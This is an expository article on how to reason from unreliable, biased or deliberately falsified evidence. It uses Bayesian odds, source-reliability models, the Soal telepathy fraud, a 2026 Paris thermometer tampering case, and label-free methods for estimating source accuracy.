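# How machines can reason from unreliable, biased or deliberately misleading evidence

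## What evidence is worth, and three ways it goes wrong

Reasoning from unreliable evidence means drawing sound conclusions from data that may be wrong, such as instrument readings, survey answers, witness statements, medical records or web pages. Statisticians, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, often using Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Random errors are easy to handle because they tend to cancel as data accumulate. It is harder to deal with errors that are mostly in one direction, either because of how someone collected the data or because someone wants the reasoner to reach a particular answer.

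### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of one in five. Prior odds are the odds before a piece of evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Between them stands the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science, in *Bayes' rule*, states the relation as a multiplication:

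$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a medical test as an example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive result, the odds of sickness are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

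Much better tests have the same problem when the condition is rare. In *A defense of Columbo*, Giulio D'Agostini (2010) imagines an HIV test that is positive for 99.9% of infected people and 0.2% of uninfected people, a likelihood ratio of about 500. If 0.25% of the population is infected, the prior odds are 1 to 399, and a positive result raises them to about 1.25 to 1, or a 56% probability of infection.

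Only the likelihood ratio matters, however improbable the evidence is in itself. D'Agostini imagines a number that came from one of two random generators. One had about a 1 in 27 million chance of producing exactly that number, and the other about 1 in 50 million. The likelihood ratio is 1.85, which is weak evidence for the first generator. So a reading that would be very improbable if a claim were true is not an argument against the claim until someone has worked out how improbable the reading would be if the claim were false.

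Likelihood ratios also multiply together, provided the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once the reasoner knows whether the claim is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of the next. D'Agostini's main example has two types of box. One holds only white balls, and the other holds one white ball and twelve black. Drawing a white ball favours the all-white box by a factor of 13, which raises its probability from 50% to 93%. Drawing white again, after returning the first ball and shaking the box, brings the combined factor to 169 and the probability to 99.4%.

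Large datasets are both persuasive and dangerous because the likelihood ratios of independent items multiply. A thousand independent items with a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 each have a combined ratio of more than 10<sup>41</sup>. A system that wrongly treats a thousand items as independent can therefore become practically certain from almost no evidence.

### The report and the fact

In the box example the reasoner sees the ball, but usually a reasoner has only a report, meaning what a source says or a dataset records, and has to work back from it to the fact. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, points out that analyses of miracle stories tend to treat common events as known data, when for those too we usually have only testimony. Palonen argues that a large body of testimony to a common event suggests that the witnesses are fairly reliable, so a single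 report of something uncommon deserves more belief than it would otherwise get. The argument requires that the same sort of process produced both kinds of report. This may not hold if a source plans to fabricate one report, because getting the routine ones right makes the fabrication easier to believe.

Lawyers call this structure cascaded inference. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* credits the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore with first noticing that most inference has this form. For example, a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene. The court has to judge first whether the defendant was there, which depends on the witness's credibility, and then how strongly being there bears on guilt.

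D'Agostini quantifies the first of those stages. A collaborator now draws the ball out of sight, throws a die, and names the true colour unless the die shows a six. If the box is all white, the chance of hearing "white" is 5/6. If the box is mixed, "white" can come from a white ball truthfully reported (1/13 × 5/6) or a black ball misreported (12/13 × 1/6). These add up to 17/78, or about 0.22, mostly from black balls. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore 3.82, compared with 13 for seeing the ball.

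The likelihood ratio of a report also has an upper limit, however decisive the reported fact would be. The limit is one divided by what D'Agostini calls the "lie factor", which is the chance of the report when the fact is absent divided by the chance of the report when it is present. For the collaborator, the lie factor is 1/5. If the second box held no white balls, seeing a white ball would settle the question, but hearing of one from this collaborator would multiply the odds by only 5.

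One spectacular report is therefore worth less than it looks. If a source has a lie factor of 1/100, a fact that would multiply the odds by ten billion multiplies them by at most 100 when that source reports it. Ten separate facts that would each multiply the odds by 10 lose much less. If each fact is certain to occur when the claim is true, each report multiplies the odds by about 9.2, and the ten together multiply them by more than four billion. That advantage disappears if the ten reports go wrong together.

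The die gives the collaborator a fresh chance of error at every draw. Many instruments are different, because a broken one stays broken. Two philosophers of science, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, therefore make the instrument's reliability an unknown of its own, alongside the hypothesis, a testable consequence of the hypothesis, and the report. A reliable instrument in their model always reports the consequence correctly. An unreliable one gives positive reports at some fixed rate whatever the facts. In their worked case:

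- the hypothesis starts at 1/2
- the consequence has probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false
- the instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and if unreliable it reports positive half the time.

A positive report raises the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8. A perfect instrument would have raised it to 3/4.

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, compare other ways to model an unreliable source. Claveau's unreliable source can be one that always gives a positive report. Osimani and Landes prefer a source that leans towards positive reports but sometimes gives negative ones. Olsson uses a sliding scale that runs from full reliability, through random answers, down to systematic lying. On a yes-or-no question, a source that the reasoner knows is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since the reasoner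 can reverse its answers. The worthless source on this scale is the one in the middle, which is right half the time whether the true answer is yes or no. Reliability is how strongly a source's reports depend on the facts. For yes-or-no questions, people usually measure it as the share of correct answers.

### One thermometer, three kinds of error

Suppose a room is at 18 °C. A reasoner who does not know this wants to work out whether it is 18 °C or 20 °C, and starts by treating the two as equally likely.

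The first thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. This is random noise, which the JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement defines as error that varies unpredictably between repeated measurements and is generally assumed to average zero. A single reading of 18 °C favours the right answer by a factor of only 1.65. But the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If a thousand readings average 18.0 °C, the odds for 18 °C are about 10<sup>217</sup> to 1.

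If the thermometer jitters as before and also reads two degrees high, the two-degree offset is systematic bias, which in the JCGM vocabulary is error that stays constant, or varies predictably, across repeats. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance in °C between the average reading and the true temperature.

| Thermometer | 1 reading | 10 readings | 100 readings | 1,000 readings |
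|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jitters | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Jitters and reads 2 °C high | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Owner alters the readings | owner's choice | owner's choice | owner's choice | owner's choice |

The further readings average out the jitter but leave the two-degree error unchanged. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error* likewise warns researchers that repeat measures cannot reduce systematic error in self-reported diets. If someone leaves snacks out of a food diary every day, a thousand entries will still omit them. A reasoner who takes the biased thermometer at face value grows more confident with the extra readings, and ends up with odds of about 10<sup>217</sup> to 1 for 20 °C, which is wrong.

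A more careful reasoner might allow a 10% chance that the thermometer reads two degrees high. A thousand readings centred on 20 °C could then come from a room at 20 °C with an unbiased thermometer or a room at 18 °C with one that reads two degrees high. The readings fit both explanations equally well, so the likelihood ratio can't rise above 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, even with a million more readings. To get past 9, the reasoner needs other evidence, such as readings from a second thermometer or a test of the first in melting ice. A known bias does little harm because the reasoner can correct for it. If the thermometer reads 2 °C in melting ice, subtracting two degrees from every reading makes it as good as the jittery one.

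Deliberate deception is harder to deal with than bias. The thermometer's owner might profit if the reasoner concludes that the temperature is 20 °C. Such an owner is an adversary, someone who chooses what the reasoner sees in order to bring about a particular conclusion or a wrong one. The owner can add two degrees to every reading and keep the natural-looking jitter, which makes the log indistinguishable from the biased thermometer's. The owner can also leave the readings unaltered on the day of the ice-bath test, so that the correction comes out as zero and the reasoner trusts the log more than before. Or the owner can alter nothing and pass on only the warm readings.

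If an owner will produce a log centred on 20 °C whatever the weather, each reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a thousand readings combined. If the reasoner puts the chance of such an owner at 10%, and otherwise trusts the thermometer, a log centred on 20 °C can change the odds by a factor of at most 10. A log centred on 18 °C would still be decisive, because this owner would never have produced it. This reasoning works only if the reasoner knows in which direction the owner wants to push the readings.

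In April 2026, someone may have tampered with a thermometer at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport. Its readings settled bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, placed on the betting site Polymarket. On 15 April, the temperature had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when the readings climbed from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* in The Straits Times. A similar spike had appeared on 6 April. Each spike set the high for its day, and bets on the two days came to nearly $1.4 million, according to *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* in The Spokesman-Review. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the police about tampering. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) wrote in *France investigates suspected tampering with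 weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the exact cause had yet to be confirmed.

The bets depended on the day's maximum temperature, so a few high readings could decide them no matter how many ordinary readings there were. Much of what made the spike suspicious was not in the temperature log. Humidity plunged at about the same time, The Straits Times reported, and betting volume on each of the two days was more than double the usual level. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, whose alerts had caught the jumps, told The Spokesman-Review that the jump was isolated, "at one single station". Polymarket then switched its Paris bets to the sensor at Le Bourget airport, but this did not remove the incentive to tamper.

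### Where evidence enters a machine

Machine reasoning takes several forms, and evidence enters each at a different place. The simplest form is a statistical estimate, in which an analyst applies a formula, such as an average, to a dataset. The rows of the dataset are the evidence, and the analyst can look at any row, drop it and run the formula again.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Its developers train it on examples already labeled by category, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Every label is a report by whoever attached it, and these reports can go wrong in the same three ways as the thermometers. Annotators' random mistakes do limited damage if there are enough examples. If annotators all mark angry customer complaints as spam, the classifier learns to do the same,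 and hiring more people with the same habit does not help. A spammer who can get messages into the training set can choose ones that will make the classifier let a later spam campaign through.

Language models, which generate text after training on very large collections of writing, take in evidence through their training data and through retrieval, in which software fetches outside documents, often through a web search, and gives the model their text along with the user's question. Errors from retrieval are easier to trace and remove, because a retrieved page has an address and perhaps a date and an author, and an operator can remove it. The influence of a training document is spread over the model's parameters, where it is much harder to find or undo. However, retrieval is quicker to attack, since a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. A false claim that enters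 through both routes may also look like two sources in agreement.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the highest temperature in Paris on 15 April 2026, and its search returns a weather archive that lists 22 °C. The archive reports what the station logged, and the log is itself only a report of the air temperature, so the answer can be wrong even if the archive copied the log perfectly. Whether the user hears about the police complaint depends largely on whether the search also found a news story about it.

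The odds form is a useful standard for judging a language model's answers, even if the model never calculates a likelihood ratio. If one anonymous page reverses a well-supported answer, the model is treating that page as though its likelihood ratio were enormous, and a ratio that large needs justification.

The reasoner starts with that question of how the report came to exist, then asks how reliable each source is and whether sources that agree are independent. It also has to find out which data never arrived, and correct for the gap or put bounds on the answer. Collecting more data does not necessarily fix the gap, and one huge survey still went badly wrong. The reasoner then checks whether anyone is manipulating the evidence, because learning theory sets far stricter limits for malicious errors than for random ones, and combines reports so that a bad minority cannot decide the result.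 The last step is to test how a language model weighs its sources and whether disinformation, false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive, has already reached a system in use.

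## Ask how the report came to exist

A reasoner that considers only hypotheses about the world can't conclude that a report is wrong. If its only options are that the room is at 18 °C or at 20 °C, a log full of 20s can only count in favour of 20. The reasoner first needs to add hypotheses about how the report arose, such as that the instrument was broken, a clerk copied the wrong column, someone passed on only the warm readings, or someone invented the log. Each hypothesis gets a prior probability and a likelihood, which is the probability of the report if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then applies to these hypotheses just as it does to those about the temperature.

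Leaving out these hypotheses means trusting the source completely. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) traces this trust to one axiom of the standard Bayesian model, which it calls Homogeneity, and works out what the other axioms allow without it.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through an extreme case in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, tested Gloria Stewart for telepathy by having her guess which of five cards was the target. Over 37,100 trials, the expected number of correct guesses by chance was 7,420 (20%), with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410 (25.4%), which is 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

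Jaynes imagines a robot that applies probability theory to whatever hypotheses it has. Suppose it has only two, pure chance and a telepathic ability that produces a hit rate of exactly 25.4%. Under telepathy, the probability of exactly 9,410 hits is about 1 in 210. That looks small, but under chance it is smaller by an enormous factor:

$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{telepathy})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{chance})}=\exp\left\{n\left[f\ln\frac{f}{p}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-p}\right]\right\}\approx 10^{136}$$

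Here *n* is the number of trials, *f* the observed hit rate and *p* the rate expected by chance. (The usual bell-curve approximation would exaggerate this ratio by a further factor of more than 10<sup>8</sup>, because it is badly wrong so far from the average.)

With a ratio that extreme, the starting odds hardly matter. Jaynes puts his own prior for extrasensory perception at about one in ten billion. He gets this number by imagining an experiment and asking how much evidence would leave him completely unsure, a method due to the statistician I. J. Good. Even starting from that prior, the two-hypothesis robot would end up assigning telepathy a probability that starts with more than 100 nines.

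Jaynes still didn't believe it, because he could think of explanations the robot didn't have. The record-keeping could have gone wrong, Mrs Stewart could have used a small mirror, the experimenters could have left out her bad days, or someone could have faked the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even when nobody meant to deceive, and thinks perhaps a hundred are worth considering. He assumes they could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could.

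Suppose a reader puts the total prior probability of error or deception at one in a thousand (an illustrative figure) and uses Jaynes's prior for telepathy. The table shows what this reader should believe after different numbers of trials, assuming Mrs Stewart's reported hit rate throughout.

| Trials reported | Chance | Error or deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
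| 100 | 99.8% | 0.23% | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 17% | 83% | 1 in 12 million |
| 37,100 | practically 0 | 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million |

The report rules out chance but does not help distinguish telepathy from deception. It multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, and deception was ten million times more probable to begin with. After the first thousand trials, the other 36,100 raise the probability of telepathy only from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 10 million. No number of further trials of the same kind can raise it above that. To convince this reader, the experimenters would have to bring the combined probability of every sort of error and deception below one in ten billion.

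Jaynes goes further and claims that sensational evidence has the opposite of its intended effect. He quotes Laplace, who wrote two centuries ago that people who tell of miracles reduce belief in them, because their stories make it very probable that the tellers are mistaken or lying. The calculation above doesn't support so strong a claim, since telepathy never becomes less probable in it than it was at the start. A report lowers belief in a claim only if the report is more probable when the claim is false than when it is true. That could happen if the score were so high that a real telepath would rarely reach it but a cheat easily could.

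The calculation also treats the trials as independent. Jaynes admits this is naive, because a few hundred trials with a steady excess of hits would already suggest a systematic cause. He expects a better model to change the numbers but not the conclusion.

### What Soal had done

In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick showed that Soal had manipulated the target sequences in his 1941–43 tests of another subject, Basil Shackleton. Her finding is the best-known evidence of fraud by Soal. It made fraud in the Stewart sessions more likely, since Soal ran those too, but did not establish it.

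Markwick and Donald West, of the Society for Psychical Research (SPR), examined the Stewart records in 2000. West summarises their findings in the Psi Encyclopedia entry *Samuel George Soal*. Most score sheets and nearly all the sheets with Stewart's guesses were modified copies. Some of the witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and when Soal's co-worker Frederick Bateman was shown one copied sheet, he said his signature on it was a forgery. On the score sheets that seemed original, Markwick noticed that some of the target digits that produced hits had an odd ink colour, depth or alignment. After seeing a sample, West could pick out such digits independently.

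The evidence of fraud therefore extends to Mrs Stewart's sessions, although how Soal raised the scores is partly guesswork. Markwick suggests that he swapped in false guess sheets, filled in to match places where he had left target digits faint or easy to change. The sheets from four sessions with Stewart in Antwerp look genuine, but she posted her guesses to Soal, who could have steamed the envelopes open and then altered his own score sheets. The Psi Encyclopedia article concludes that none of the Stewart experiments is trustworthy. It counts somewhat fewer guesses than Jaynes does, over 33,000 under the usual set-up, with 25% correct, which is still far beyond what chance would produce.

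SPR's *Dr Soal*, a notice of West and Markwick's full study, leaves open whether Soal was deluded, cynical, or trying to persuade others of something he sincerely believed. Jaynes's argument holds in each case because it depends only on how easily the report could have appeared without telepathy.

### The ceiling on what one report can do

The same reasoning limits what any report can do. D'Agostini's lie factor sets such a limit but takes two probabilities to work out. A simpler limit needs only *e*, the probability that the source would make this report even if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is then

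$$\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{claim false})}\leq\frac{1}{e}$$

because the top of the fraction is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If a company would announce a breakthrough one time in 20 when it has none, its announcement multiplies the odds by at most 20. A claim that started at odds of 1 to 999 rises to a probability of about 2%, however impressive the breakthrough would be.

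The strength of a report as evidence depends on the total chance of a false report by any route, so making one part of a process more precise may help very little. Suppose a laboratory test gives a false match once in a billion, but sample mix-ups by staff produce one once in a thousand. A reported match can then multiply the odds of a true match by at most about 1,000. Better labels on the tubes might raise that limit, but improving the chemistry will not.

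The limit is less useful for very detailed reports, because any exact score is improbable whether the source is honest or not. It is better to compare how probable the same details are in each case, as D'Agostini's lie factor does. For the reader in the table, the lie factor of the Stewart report is about 1/1000, which matches the 1,000-fold increase in the probability of telepathy before it stopped rising.

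A source that reports something very surprising therefore has to make a false report less likely if it wants to be believed. Jaynes faced this problem when he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a Bayesian method for estimating frequencies in signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance. Jaynes writes that other researchers would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement in resolution. They claimed an improvement of several orders of magnitude, and at first people did not believe them. They won the doubters over by publishing many worked analyses and giving away the software, so that anyone could try the method on data they chose themselves, which would probably have exposed a false claim.

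Soal had taken precautions as well. In *S.G. Soal*, the statistician Chris Scott (1988) describes how witnesses attended the Shackleton sessions and how the experimenters copied the score sheets by hand and posted the copies to C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher. Broad found the results convincing enough to publish a paper on them in 1944. But Soal mostly resisted letting other experimenters test Shackleton, whereas doubters could run Bretthorst's test without him.

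### A source that may or may not be reliable

In practice the reasoner rarely knows *e* and has to build it from a judgement about the source. Bovens and Hartmann do this with two numbers, the probability *r* that the source is reliable and the probability *a* that an unreliable source affirms the claim, whatever the facts. (Here the source reports on the claim directly, without a separate testable consequence.)

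If the claim is true, the source affirms it either because it is reliable or because it is unreliable and happens to say yes. The probability is r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source affirms it, so *e* is (1 − r)a. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}$$

With *r* and *a* both at 0.5, this is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3.

The report also changes how far the reasoner should trust the source. If the claim has prior probability *h*, the probability that the source is reliable after it affirms the claim is

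$$\frac{rh}{rh+(1-r)a}$$

The table gives both results for a source with *r* and *a* at 0.5.

| Prior for the claim | Claim after the report | Trust in the source after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

For the claim with a prior of 0.01, the report roughly triples belief in the claim and leaves almost no trust in the source. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the everyday example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. The listener should then find a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable. In this model, trust falls whenever *h* is less than *a*, that is, whenever the claim was less likely to be true than an unreliable source was to affirm it.

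*a* therefore matters as much as *r*. If an unreliable source would have only a 1% chance of making this claim, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 101. A witness who names one obscure street out of hundreds may justify a ratio that high, because a careless witness would probably have named another. But *a* is the chance that this source would make the claim if it were unreliable, not the chance that a random guess would match it. If the witness has a reason to name that street, *a* could be close to 1, and with *r* still at 0.5 the ratio falls to about 2.

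People seem to revise their trust in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model experimentally and found support for it. Participants at first lowered their trust in a source that affirmed an unlikely claim. In a longer paper, Madsen and co-authors describe the model's predicted path of trust as U-shaped. If several independent sources affirm the claim with a prior of 0.01, all with *r* and *a* at 0.5, trust in the first source is 0.02 after one report. After five reports it is back up to 0.47, because the claim itself now has a probability of 0.71. That recovery depends on the sources being independent, and too much unanimity among witnesses can itself be suspicious.

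A second positive report from the same source can even lower the probability of a hypothesis. Bovens and Hartmann show this with a hypothesis that has two testable consequences. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50%, and each consequence has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and if unreliable it gives a positive report 90% of the time, regardless of the truth. One positive report raises the hypothesis to 51.3%. A positive report on the other consequence then lowers it to 50.6%, because each test is weak evidence and two positives in a row make it more likely that the instrument is unreliable.

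The model's main simplification is to assume that an unreliable source ignores the facts completely, when many poor sources still respond to them. A newspaper with a strong slant may exaggerate a minister's mistakes but still report more of them when the minister makes more. For such a source, the reasoner can skip *r* and *a* and directly estimate how often the source would make the report if the claim were true and how often if it were false.

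### Readers who start from different beliefs

Readers who trust a source less because it says implausible things will trust accurate sources less when their own beliefs are wrong. *The Temporal Dynamics* calls this kind of revision belief-based, because the reader checks the report against current beliefs without being able to find out whether it was true. It cites *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people revise their trust this way.

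The problem can spread from one question to another. The blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Jaynes considers what happens when two people with different prior views receive the same data. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, their views can easily diverge. For example, Ann thinks a claim is 90% likely and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. Neither knows anything about two sources, X and Y, so both set *r* and *a* at 0.5 for each. X affirms the claim and Y denies it.

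The two reports cancel out, and neither reader changes their mind about the claim. But Ann now gives X a 60% chance of being reliable and Y about 7%, while Ben gives X about 7% and Y 60%. X then says yes and Y says no to an unrelated question, on which both readers had been at 50%. Ann moves to 77% and Ben to 23%, even though they received the same reports and made no arithmetic mistakes.

Testing the sources on questions whose answers Ann and Ben both already accept would bring their beliefs closer together again. Suppose they ask X five such yes-or-no questions after the first disagreement, and X gets all five right. An unreliable source would do that one time in 32. Ben's trust in X rises from 7% to 70%, and his belief in the original claim rises from 10% to 71%. Ann's belief in the claim ends up above 99%. They still differ, but Ben now thinks the claim that made him distrust X is probably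 true.

Bovens and Hartmann describe testing an archaeological dating technique in the same way, on objects with dates carved into them. The test questions have to be independent of the disputed claim, or the results will be open to the same dispute. The reasoner also has to be sure of the answers. If the reasoner checks one doubtful instrument against another and the two agree on something improbable, trust in both may fall. A source planning one important lie can still pass the test by answering everything else honestly.

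A more cautious rule is to lower trust in a source only when its report is known to be false. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) builds this rule into a logic for combining sources, with a hospital as its example. Doctors A and B disagree about whether a patient has some condition, so they cannot both be experts on it. A fully reliable source then establishes that another patient has the condition, but A says that this patient does not, so A is not an expert on it. The rule protects an honest source with surprising news, because surprise alone does not lower trust. But a source that makes only uncheckable claims will never lose any trust.

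### When deception explains too much

Another objection is that a reasoner can dismiss any evidence by supposing that the source is mistaken or lying. Jaynes gives a good example that counts against his own reasoning. When Laplace was young, educated people did not believe in meteorites. Stones falling from the sky seemed absurd to anyone who knew mechanics, so they dismissed the stories as ignorant folklore. After stones fell at L'Aigle in France in 1803, and the physicist Biot and others studied the fragments, educated people changed their minds, including Laplace. The earlier sceptics had reasoned much as Jaynes did about Mrs Stewart. Jaynes accepts this, and concludes that people who reason consistently can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

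The weak point is the prior probability of deception, which people can easily set by temperament. In *ed jaynes outta control* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes with some amazement another passage from Jaynes's book. Jaynes starts with the reasonable point that the television news shows only that a reporter has claimed something. He then says that even pictures can no longer convince us, because all the major American networks had faked some videotapes. But he says that only about one experiment a decade by his scientific colleagues turns out to have been wrong. These are both estimates of how often a source makes false reports, but the passage gives no count for either, and both favor his own profession.

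A vague deception hypothesis should also get a lower likelihood than Jaynes gave it, because a cheat could have produced any score. If the hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over every score from 7,420 to 37,100, then 9,410 has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. That is about 140 times lower than its probability under telepathy with a hit rate of exactly 25.4%. Telepathy would still have been less probable than deception, because its prior probability was ten million times lower and the 25.4% was itself chosen to fit the data. But if the prior probabilities had been closer, a factor of 140 could have changed which hypothesis was more probable.

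To recover that factor, one has to specify what form the deception took and what traces it should have left. Scott recounts several attempts to do this for the Shackleton experiments. In 1955 G. R. Price showed that Soal could have cheated with the help of two other participants, but this established only that fraud was possible. C. E. M. Hansel then proposed that the person looking at the cards had been switching them. Some features of the data seemed to fit, but Soal showed that the proposal could not account for all the results, which he could do only because Hansel had been specific.

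A more successful hypothesis came from a participant, Mrs Albert, who reported seeing Soal change 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. If she was right, the records should show too few 1s and too many hits on 4s and 5s. In 1973 C. Scott and P. Haskell found strong statistical evidence of such changes in three of the 40 sittings, including the one where Mrs Albert said she saw it. The changes could account for all the apparent telepathy in those three sittings. Believers can explain away evidence too, and almost all the parapsychologists who commented still rejected the charge of fraud.

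Most of them conceded after Markwick's work five years later. She found that Soal had reused runs of target digits from earlier sessions, sometimes with extra digits inserted, and that the inserted digits were nearly always hits. Laziness could explain reusing old digits, but not inserting digits where they matched the guesses. Markwick worked from the handwritten copies that the experimenters had posted to Broad. Soal had said years earlier that he had lost the originals on a train.

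## Estimate how reliable each source is without an answer key

To weigh a report from a doubtful source, a reasoner needs a numerical estimate of the source's reliability. A reasoner with an answer key, meaning known correct answers to some of the questions, can count how often the source is right. Often there is no key, as when a hospital has five doctors' opinions on every patient but no way to find out who was right. The opinions still give some evidence of each doctor's reliability, because accurate sources tend to agree. Two people who are nearly always right will nearly always give the same answer, while two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree only about half the time.

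### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose sources A, B and C have each answered the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A and B gave the same answer to 740 of them, A and C to 680, and B and C to 635. Code each yes as +1 and each no as −1. The product of two sources' answers to a question is then +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The average product over all the questions is 0.48 for A and B, 0.36 for A and C, and 0.27 for B and C.

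Two assumptions turn these averages into accuracies. One is that the sources' errors are independent, and the other is that each source is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Define a source's strength as

$$a = 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

so that a source that is always right has a strength of 1, a coin-tosser 0, and a source that is always wrong −1. Strength is also the average product of the source's answers with the true answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, show that the unknown true answer *y* then drops out when two sources are multiplied together, because *y* times itself is always 1:

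$$a_A\,a_B=\text{average of }(v_A\,y)(v_B\,y)=\text{average of }v_A\,v_B$$

Here *v* stands for a source's answer. The three averages therefore give three equations in three unknowns, and the strength of A is

$$a_A=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.36}{0.27}}=0.8$$

Dividing 0.48 and 0.36 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.45 for C. The accuracies are 90% for A, 80% for B and 72.5% for C. As a check, A and B should both be right on 72% of questions (0.9 × 0.8) and both be wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so they should agree on 74%, or 740 questions in 1,000.

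Two sources would not have been enough, since a product of 0.48 could come from strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 or of 0.96 and 0.5. With only two, people may be tempted to treat one as infallible. Walter and Irwig give a medical example, assuming that a senior clinician is always right, and warn that this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. If the reasoner took A's answers as the truth, it would estimate B's accuracy at 74% instead of 80% and C's at 68% instead of 72.5%, because it would count some of A's mistakes against B and C.

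The method also needs many questions. With only 100, the average product for B and C could easily be 0.17 instead of 0.27, which would make A's estimated accuracy just over 100%.

The assumption of equal accuracy on both answers fails badly when one answer is rare. Suppose the true answer is no 95% of the time, and three people say no to everything. They always agree, so every product is 1 and the equations make all three perfect. In fact they are right 95% of the time and their reports carry no information. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, deal with this by using balanced accuracy, π, which is the average of a source's accuracy on the yes questions and its accuracy on the no questions. They also subtract each source's average answer before multiplying, which turns the average product into a covariance:

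$$\text{covariance of }i\text{ and }j=(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2)$$

where *b* is the share of true answers that are yes minus the share that are no. The three people who always say no now have a covariance of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

When 95% of the answers are no, the factor 1 − *b*² is only 0.19, so informative sources produce covariances about a fifth as large as they would on an even split. The factor is the same for every pair, so the reasoner can rank the sources without knowing its value. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) also uses averages taken over three sources at a time, and proves that the estimated accuracies then approach the true ones as questions accumulate, provided the errors are independent.

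In one simulation, Parisi and colleagues generated 100 sources with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80% and had each answer 600 questions. The best source came first in the estimated ranking at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

### Dawid and Skene's loop

Many problems have more than two possible answers, and sources that confuse some of them more than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a method for such cases, with patient records in mind. It works as a loop:

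1. Guess the answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each source against the guesses, in a table of how often it gives each answer when the true answer is yes, when it is no, and so on. Count how common each true answer is as well.
3. Reweight the reports. For each question, start from how common each answer is, multiply by the matching entry in every source's table, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
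4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The table shows the results of running the loop on the answers from A, B and C when half of the true answers are yes.

| Estimated accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (majority vote) | 89.3% | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| Round 2 | 88.1% | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Round 4 | 88.5% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
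| Round 8 | 89.2% | 80.5% | 72.7% |
| True value | 90.0% | 80.0% | 72.5% |

The first round overrates B and C because each source's own vote helps decide the majority. Later rounds slowly correct this. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure".

At the true accuracies, a report from A multiplies the odds on the answer it gives by 9, one from B by 4 and one from C by about 2.6. If A says yes while B and C say no, the odds on yes are 9 to 10.5, a probability of 46%, so the majority's answer is only slightly more likely to be right.

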